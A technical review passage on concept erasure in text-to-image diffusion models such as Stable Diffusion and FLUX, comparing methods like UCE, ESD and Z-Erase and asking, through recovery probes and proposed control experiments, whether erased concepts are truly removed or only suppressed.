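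Kumar and colleagues also ran three automatic searches for prompts that bring the target back. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the searches succeeded in 43% to 55% of cases against UCE and 25% to 37% against BLOCK. On FLUX, they succeeded in 24% to 30% of cases against UCE and 12% to 19% against BLOCK. The rate for unedited FLUX was only 28% to 30%, so UCE again gave almost no protection. This unedited rate is close to the table's rates for styles, which suggests that the searches mostly targeted styles.

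The paper describes BLOCK as permanent even when users have the weights, because the model needs the replaced layer. That is true for someone who has only the edited copy, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are public, so anyone can copy the original layers back. BLOCK also leaves the denoiser after the replaced layer unchanged, so a latent that already contains a golf ball should still produce an image of one.

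### Training the text side of the blocks

In *EraseAnything*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune FLUX instead of solving for new matrices. They describe their method as the first made for flow-based generators like FLUX. According to Jiang and colleagues, it tunes the separate text branches of FLUX's blocks.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes training that alternates between two problems, both solved by adjusting LoRA adapters. The first steers the model's predictions away from the target, using an objective like ESD's, and penalises attention at the target's token positions. The second tries to preserve everything else, partly by training on unrelated images and partly through a term that compares the target's attention features with those of a synonym and of other concepts. Because training runs the whole model, the adapters learn from the text vectors each block actually receives, which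 a closed-form edit can't do.

The available comparisons come from papers that promote rival methods. *Differential Vector Erasure* reports tests on FLUX in which each edit erased three objects. Across ten sets of objects, average recognition of the targets fell from 88% to 21% with EraseAnything (labelled EA there) and to 3% with the paper's own method. Other objects were recognised in 55% of cases with EraseAnything and 72% with the paper's method. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Kumar and colleagues found that objects erased with EraseAnything still appeared in 35% of images. Both tests used plain prompts.

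Jiang and colleagues set out to erase concepts from *single-stream* transformers such as Z-Image, in which text and image tokens share the same query, key and value matrices. Fine-tuning these matrices directly turned the images into noise. UCE would be just as risky, because it moves every input that overlaps with the target vector, and in these models the inputs include image features.

Their solution, Z-Erase, applies a LoRA change $\Delta W$ to the text tokens only:

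$$x_i \mapsto (W + \Delta W)\,x_i, \qquad h_p \mapsto W h_p .$$

In effect, this gives the two kinds of token separate matrices again. No single matrix can replace both, so the change has to remain a separate add-on, which someone with the weights could delete.

Z-Erase trains with an ESD-style objective and the same kind of attention penalty as EraseAnything. At each step it also adjusts how strongly it protects other concepts, so that erasure can harm them only up to a set tolerance. The score for the target fell from 24.7 to 23.1 on ten objects, and from 33.6 to 26.1 on ten styles. Jiang and colleagues call these scores accuracies, but they look more like CLIP similarities, since a modern generator surely draws a church more than a quarter of the time when prompted for one. If so, the change for objects is small. UCE, adapted in the same way, reached 20.1 for objects, but its score for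 unrelated objects, calculated from the paper's balance score, was 20.6, compared with 30.5 for Z-Erase, so UCE had evidently damaged almost everything.

Jiang and colleagues also tested beyond plain prompts, using an unsafe concept and 285 prompts. With Z-Erase, the concept still appeared in 10.5% of images, and automatic prompt searches raised that to between 25% and 43%. With EraseAnything, adapted to the same model, the rate rose from 14.4% to between 24% and 44%. Z-Erase, the newer method, therefore has almost no advantage against someone who searches for prompts.

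Another experiment in the same paper shows how much depends on the target word. The detector found an unsafe concept 649 times in images from the unedited model. Training with only the attention penalty and the protection of other concepts left 314 detections, and adding the ESD-style objective reduced this to 161. Turning attention away from the word therefore left nearly half of the detections, but some of those 314 may come from prompts that only imply the concept, not from the word itself.

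### Changing the values during generation

Uni-AdaVD does not change any weights. At each attention layer, it removes the part of the text values that points in the target's direction, with a strength that varies by layer. Zhou and colleagues chose to edit the values after an experiment on FLUX in which they swapped either the keys or the values between a "cat" prompt and a "dog" prompt. Swapping the values changed which animal appeared, while swapping the keys made little difference.

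For T5, the method averages the vectors of all the target's word tokens and uses that average at every text position, because no single token reliably holds the concept. Repeating the removal in every layer should help when the target returns to a text position between blocks. But the method leaves the image values unchanged to protect picture quality, so whatever the image tokens have already picked up can keep passing between tokens.

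Zhou and colleagues report that Uni-AdaVD resists prompt searches, whether or not the search has access to the weights. Its predecessor, AdaVD, did less well in Kumar and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where erased objects still appeared in 39% of images.

### How far do the findings from Stable Diffusion 1.4 carry over?

Researchers have tested most erasure methods only on the older models. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 earlier methods and the models that each paper or its official code covers. Nineteen cover the first generation of Stable Diffusion, five cover FLUX, and only one covers Stable Diffusion 3. The list omits some recent work, including BLOCK, but *GEM*, another method for the newer transformers, also describes erasure research as struggling to keep up.

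The argument about the denoiser's own knowledge should carry over almost unchanged, since a transformer also learns to complete noisy pictures and most of the methods above don't change that ability. The size of the effect may differ. FLUX.1-dev has guidance trained into its weights, so it doesn't need a second pass with an empty prompt. Z-Image Turbo needs only nine steps, so if the original model ran the first five or ten, it would determine most or all of the picture.

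Descriptions and synonyms should remain a problem too, since they don't depend on the kind of attention. Leaks between words may be worse with T5, which has no causal mask. The end-of-text findings carry over least, because the 70 near-copies of one summary are specific to how Stable Diffusion 1.x fills its empty positions. FLUX instead has one pooled CLIP vector, and its padding can store information during denoising.

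The percentages don't apply to these models. UCE has no standard form in them. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the embedding layers, where it leaves golf balls in 76% of images. Kumar and colleagues apply it to the attention matrices. Jiang and colleagues apply it to a version of Z-Image with the text separated out, where it ruins unrelated objects. The robustness tests of BLOCK and Z-Erase described here all alter the prompt, so they give little evidence about learned embeddings, half-drawn latents or reference images, the probes that recovered the most from edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

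## Do the leaks show that the concept was never removed?

After a UCE edit, a golf ball can come back through a description, a learned embedding or a half-drawn latent, and probably through a photo as well. Whether this means that the edit never removed it depends on what counts as removal. There are at least three possible standards:

- **The prompt standard:** no ordinary prompt makes the model draw the target.
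- **The no-input standard:** nothing makes the model draw the target, whether a prompt, a learned vector, a starting latent or a change to its internal activations.
- **The never-trained standard:** under every probe, the model behaves like one whose training data never included the target.

UCE doesn't fully meet even the prompt standard, since long descriptions of an object still produce it about a third as often as before the edit.

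No useful image generator can meet the no-input standard, because any good denoiser given an image of a golf ball with a little noise added will return a golf ball, even if it has never seen one. A model that produces only static would meet the standard. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unstable Unlearning* that such a model would get a perfect score on any unlearning test, so they only count models that can still draw other things.

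The never-trained standard requires comparing the edited model with one that was never trained on the concept. A model never trained on golf balls can still draw white spheres and dimpled surfaces, and it might combine them if a prompt described a dimpled white sphere. If a probe makes the edited model draw a golf ball, this therefore counts against removal only if the never-trained model would not have drawn one under the same probe.

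### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues, who compared seven erasure methods, observe that a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even for a meaningless prompt such as "asdf hjasfk". So if an edited model produces a landscape for the prompt "golf ball", it may have lost the concept, or the prompt may no longer trigger it.

Researchers have proposed two conceptual models of erasure. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the edit changes where the prompt steers the image, but the denoiser can still draw the target. In *destruction-based removal*, the edit makes the target unlikely, so the prompt still steers toward it but the model draws the nearest thing it can. In the Bayes' rule decomposition of the denoiser's estimate, avoidance changes $\nabla \log p(c \mid z_t)$ and destruction changes $\nabla \log p(z_t)$.

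UCE almost has to work by avoidance, because it changes only matrices that take in text. Lu and colleagues also classify both versions of ESD as avoidance, including ESD-u, which doesn't change the cross-attention layers. They classify gradient ascent as destruction. They don't claim that every method fits one category, and they report that the task vector, STEREO and MACE behave differently depending on the probe.

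Their ideal for destruction requires that the model never generate the concept under any circumstances and that it keep no knowledge of the concept. These requirements can conflict, because a model never trained on the concept would meet the second but still fail the first whenever someone gave it a nearly finished picture of it.

Lu and colleagues also ask whether erasing Van Gogh should erase Edvard Munch, whose style is related, and leave the question open. The never-trained standard suggests that the model should keep whatever it would have learned about Munch without Van Gogh's paintings. Destruction-based methods probably remove more than that, since they tend to damage related concepts.

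### What the algebra settles for UCE

The best evidence that plain UCE only suppresses a concept is that the edit can be reversed. The transformation $M$ that the edit applies to the text vectors almost always has an inverse, and applying $M^{-1}$ restores the original model exactly.

Even if $M^{-1}$ counts as outside help, whatever it brings back must already have been in the edited weights. If someone applied the same edit to a model that had never seen a golf ball and then undid it with the same $M^{-1}$, they would get back the never-trained model, which still couldn't draw golf balls on request. For this one probe, the control experiment can be done on paper, and it shows that plain UCE fails the never-trained standard.

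The argument doesn't cover methods that change each layer differently, such as ESD-x or the adapters in MACE. It also doesn't show that the golf ball produced by a learned embedding or an image prompt comes from the weights, since those probes add information of their own. Experiments are needed to settle both questions.

### Fine-tuning on something else

One way to avoid supplying the target is to train the edited model further on pictures of other things. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on other randomly chosen concepts from the same domain. They erased 100 celebrities in one task and three objects (automobiles, ships and birds) in another. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concepts.

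| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Objects, after erasure | Objects, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The celebrity results are strong evidence that the edited models still stored the erased concepts. A model can't learn one particular person's face, or which name goes with it, from photos of other people, so the faces that returned after ESD and MACE must have come from the edited weights. The object results are a little weaker as evidence, because a model that can generate trucks already has much of what it needs to generate cars.

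Almost nothing returned after UCE, even though the algebra shows that UCE deletes nothing. So this test can miss a concept that the model still holds. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that the target stays suppressed after UCE because the edit maps it directly to a broader concept, such as "a person". Further training on people puts no particular pressure on the model to undo that mapping.

Their theory of why concepts return is less helpful for telling storage from relearning. They analyse a linear model that estimates the noise as $Wx_t$, where $x_t$ is the noisy input, and assume that erasure was perfect, so that $P_C W = 0$ for the projection $P_C$ onto the erased directions. The gradient of the training loss in those directions then works out to

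$$P_C\,\nabla_W L = -2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;P_C .$$

Training therefore changes the erased directions even though the model kept nothing in them. The expression doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data, and it would be the same if the model had never learned those directions. In this simplified setting, what returns is newly learned.

### Fine-tuning on the target

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, ask directly whether erasure removes the ability to draw a concept or only blocks certain prompts. They erased ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, once with UCE and once with ESD, and then tried to bring each concept back with two kinds of brief fine-tuning:

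- **DreamBooth**, a personalisation technique, ties a rare made-up word to a few reference pictures. Liu and Zhang trained the denoiser on pictures of the target for 500 steps, and also on pictures of a broader class to limit overfitting.
- **ESD-Attack** runs ESD's objective in reverse for about 200 steps. It trains the attention layers to respond to the target's name with a noise estimate that points toward the target.

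They used ResNet-50 to recognise the objects.

| Target and erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After ESD-Attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| Ten objects, UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |
| Golf ball, ESD | 93.3% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 33.8% |
| Golf ball, UCE | 93.3% | 68.5% | 90.5% | 15.0% |
| Chain saw, UCE | 77.3% | 0.0% | 43.0% | 98.5% |

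The paper's text gives 59.0% for ESD-Attack on UCE, but the ten results in its table average 48.8%. Restoring the cassette player took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with ESD-Attack on a single consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that both erasure methods leave the underlying representations largely intact.

Both techniques work strikingly fast, but they may add the concept they are meant to detect. DreamBooth trains on pictures of the target. After UCE, it raised recognition of chain saws to 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for the original model. At least part of that result must be newly learned, because a model can't recover more than it had. DreamBooth also lowered recognition of golf balls from 68.5% to 15.0%, so it is an unreliable measure of what remains.

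The meaning of the ESD-Attack results depends on a detail of the training target,

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(c_*) + \gamma\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(c) - \epsilon_\theta(\text{empty})\big),$$

where $c$ is the target's prompt, $c_*$ a broader one such as "a photo of a building", and $\gamma$ a strength. If $\theta$ stands for the original model, that model is teaching the edited one to draw the target, which could also work on a model that had never seen it. If $\theta$ stands for the edited model, nothing comes from outside, and the recovery is strong evidence of storage. The notation suggests the original model, but elsewhere Liu and Zhang describe the method as using signals inside the erased one.

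They also give no results for a model that never learned the concept. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the model relearned chain saws in four minutes because it still held some of the concept, or because a model new to chain saws would learn them just as fast.

How quickly a concept returns also depends on which weights the erasure changed. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that golf balls came back after ESD-u with only 50 fine-tuning images, and that ESD-x was about four times as robust. It attributes the difference to ESD-u changing the same weights as ordinary fine-tuning. With learned embeddings, however, ESD-x leaked about twice as much as ESD-u. Since the order reverses between the two tests, neither ranking can simply reflect how much of the concept each method left behind.

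### Learning a style from scratch

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) come close to providing the missing comparison in *Opt-In Art*, although they weren't studying erasure. They trained a model with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about nine million photographs, after filtering out paintings, drawings and similar art. Because CLIP's training images included paintings, they replaced its text encoder with BERT, which was trained only on text. Then they trained a small LoRA adapter on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists.

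The model learned the styles well. In a user study, 76.2% of participants thought its images matched an artist's style better than those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the artist's name. It also did about as well as Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same adapter. The filter wasn't perfect, but Ren and colleagues found no paintings in a sample of 10,000 of the pictures it left in.

If a model that has hardly seen a painting can learn a style from about 20 of them, then an edited model relearning Van Gogh's style from a few pictures is very weak evidence that it had kept the style. This argument is probably weaker for objects, because a model may have to learn a new shape as well as a new surface appearance.

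In the same paper, StyleAligned, a technique that transfers a style from a reference picture, scored 0.47 for style similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only 0.22 on the photograph-only model. This suggests that this kind of technique is a more informative probe than fine-tuning, which did not reveal which model had already been trained on art. The two models also differ in text encoder and amount of training, so exposure to art may not explain the whole gap.

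### Adding a cat to the activations

SAE-Audit, a probe from Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, leaves the edited model's weights and prompts unchanged. It adds a signal to the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The signal comes from the original model:

1. Shi and colleagues write pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog". They keep cases in which the original model draws a cat and the edited model doesn't.
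2. They choose three places in the denoiser where the original model responds most strongly to the difference between the two prompts.
3. At each place they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.
4. They pick ten features per place that respond to cats in the original model and respond less after the edit.
5. They combine the original model's average responses on those features into a direction, and add it to the edited model's activations at every image position and every step.

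The control adds a direction built by assigning the same values to randomly chosen features. A concept counts as recovered if a detector finds it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the random direction and the difference is significant in a paired statistical test.

They applied this to 13 concepts and six erasure methods, five of which change only the cross-attention. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough usable cases, and 40 of those met the criterion. Recovery was common for objects and nudity (26 of 28 combinations) and much rarer for styles and copyrighted concepts (14 of 39). After UCE, the detector found the cat in 76% of images, the fire hydrant in 92% and Seurat's style in 78%, but Van Gogh's style in only 15% and Monet's in none.

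The count of 40 is somewhat generous because it includes any combination that passed under either of two rules for choosing the three places. Shi and colleagues ran every combination under both rules, which gave 22 and 37 recoveries. They had also seen some test results before they settled parts of the method, so they call this comparison exploratory.

They then repeated the test for cats and UCE on new scenes, with the procedure fixed in advance. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the probe and in none of 48 with the random direction. The difference of 14.6 points is below the 20-point margin. But the same detector found a cat in only 21 of 48 images from the original model, so the probe reached a third of the original model's rate. Choosing the features differently, with the same places and strength, also gave 21 of 48.

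Human raters were more favourable. Three people judged 20 images per condition and accepted an image if at least two of them found a recognisable cat in the scene the prompt described. They accepted 10 images with the cat direction, 1 with the random direction and 16 from the original model. In a small test on FLUX with English springers, the gap was slight (11 of 48 against 8 of 48).

### Was the cat stored or supplied?

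Shi and colleagues point out that the direction itself carries information about the target, so how much the edited model retained is unresolved. To test what the direction can do by itself, they added an early version of it, made for ESD-x, to prompts for a dog. A cat appeared in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 of 40 without the direction. When they added it to prompts for a truck, a cat appeared in 5 of 40.

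The direction can produce a cat that the prompt didn't ask for, but the edited model's own layers have to arrange the parts. The direction amounts to at most 3,840 numbers, the same for every image position, so it can't specify where the ears go. In some failures, fur fills the frame but there is no cat, or a single eye and a nose appear at the edge of the picture, as we would expect if the layers failed to arrange the parts.

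On the other hand, the model was also trained on images of foxes, dogs and lynxes. A push toward fur, whiskers and pointed ears might be enough to make it combine what it learned from those animals into something a detector classifies as a cat. The push was also more than a slight cue, since its chosen strength was often 16 or 32 times the average response.

The low recovery of styles is also ambiguous, because the recovery method may have missed styles that the model could still produce. When Shi and colleagues added the full average difference between activations, without reducing it to a few features, Van Gogh's style returned in 65% of UCE's images. The sparse direction had failed because of how they built it, so its failure is weak evidence of what the model had lost.

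The dispute between "only suppressed" and "we can't tell" comes down to how much each probe brings along. A rough ranking, from least to most:

| Probe | What it brings about the target |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on other subjects | Nothing directly, though some subjects may resemble the target |
| Undoing a closed-form edit | The text vectors and settings of the edit |
| Extra noise, keeping the best image | A judge that recognises the target |
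| Descriptions and searched prompts | Words for its appearance, or tokens chosen because they bring it back |
| Direction from the original model | Three short lists of numbers taken from its response to the target |
| Learned embedding | 768 numbers fitted to pictures of the target |
| Image prompt | A summary of one picture, and an adapter trained on millions of others |
| Half-drawn or inverted latent | A spatial layout of the target, sometimes in full detail |
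| Fine-tuning on the target | Pictures of the target and changes to millions of weights |

The order is a judgement, since the number of values a probe can set isn't the same as how much it reveals about the target. For example, an inverted latent in *M-ErasureBench* reveals far more than the faint outline in a five-step start.

A success near the top of the table is good evidence that the model kept the concept, but a success near the bottom may show only that the probe works. A failure is stronger evidence of removal near the bottom than near the top. It is fairly good evidence of removal when a learned embedding fitted to 100 pictures can't bring a golf ball back after gradient ascent, but hardly evidence when fine-tuning on unrelated pictures fails to bring it back after UCE.

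### The missing control

Tests with image prompts need a control model that was never trained on the target. The same control would help with the other probes. Ren and colleagues' photograph-only model comes close, but it has no edited counterpart to compare it with.

Training two models separately wouldn't work for SAE-Audit. Each would develop its own internal coordinates, so a cat direction from one would mean nothing in the other. A shared starting point would help:

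1. Train a model on data without any golf balls, with a text encoder that has never seen pictures.
2. Make two copies. Train one further on data that includes golf balls, and the other for equally long on the same data without them.
3. Erase golf balls from the first copy.
4. Run the same probe on both copies, and on the first copy as it was before the erasure.

If $r$ is the rate at which a golf ball appears under the probe, then

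$$\frac{r_{\text{edited}} - r_{\text{never trained}}}{r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{never trained}}}$$

estimates the share of the stored concept that survived the edit, as far as this probe can reach it. To take made-up numbers, suppose the rates are 60% for the edited copy, 45% for the never-trained one and 95% before the edit. The share is then 30%, although 60% looked like an almost complete failure of the erasure. If the never-trained copy draws as many golf balls as the original, the formula has no answer and the probe is useless for this purpose.

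The design has weaknesses. A concept that the model learns late may be stored differently in its weights from one it learned throughout training, and may be easier to erase. Photos of golf courses would also have to be removed if a ball is visible in them. The experiment would take a lot of computing time, but not a prohibitive amount. Ren and colleagues needed about 11,000 hours on A100 graphics cards, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a smaller model would probably be enough for a first test.

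### When is suppression enough?

The prompt standard may be all that matters for a company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only text. Users can't add directions to the activations, load an adapter or supply their own starting latent. They can still type synonyms and descriptions, and run automatic searches that need only the model's outputs. A third of such searches succeeded against UCE for unsafe content, so a plain UCE edit is a weak safeguard even in this setting. But the company can also filter the output and repair the edit when someone finds a gap.

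This holds only as long as the service accepts only text. If users can upload a reference photo, the image routes become available. If they can also fine-tune the model on their own pictures, they can use the route in the last row of the table, and it then makes little difference to what they can produce whether the concept was stored in the model or supplied by them.

Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can use any probe. UCE's reversibility becomes a practical weakness if a developer publishes a new model only in edited form, because anyone who knows the text vectors and settings used in the edit can recover the original matrices.

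Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that a user who fine-tunes a released model for some harmless purpose may unknowingly undo the developer's erasure, and that it isn't clear which of them is then responsible. Their figures suggest that the risk depends heavily on the erasure method. Unrelated fine-tuning nearly wiped out ESD's erasure but barely changed UCE's, even though UCE's edit provably deletes nothing.

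Even perfect removal offers limited protection against someone who wants the concept back. The photograph-only model came close to never having been trained on paintings, yet about 20 examples were enough to teach it an artist's style. Ren and colleagues likewise conclude that restricting the training data may not protect artists. If the concept were truly removed, a person would have to find pictures and train an adapter, which is only slightly more work than undoing an edit.

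The never-trained standard matters most when someone objects to the weights themselves. An artist may not want a company to keep anything its model learned from her paintings, whether or not a user can get it out. Suppression doesn't address that objection on any kind of service, and for plain UCE this follows from the algebra alone.
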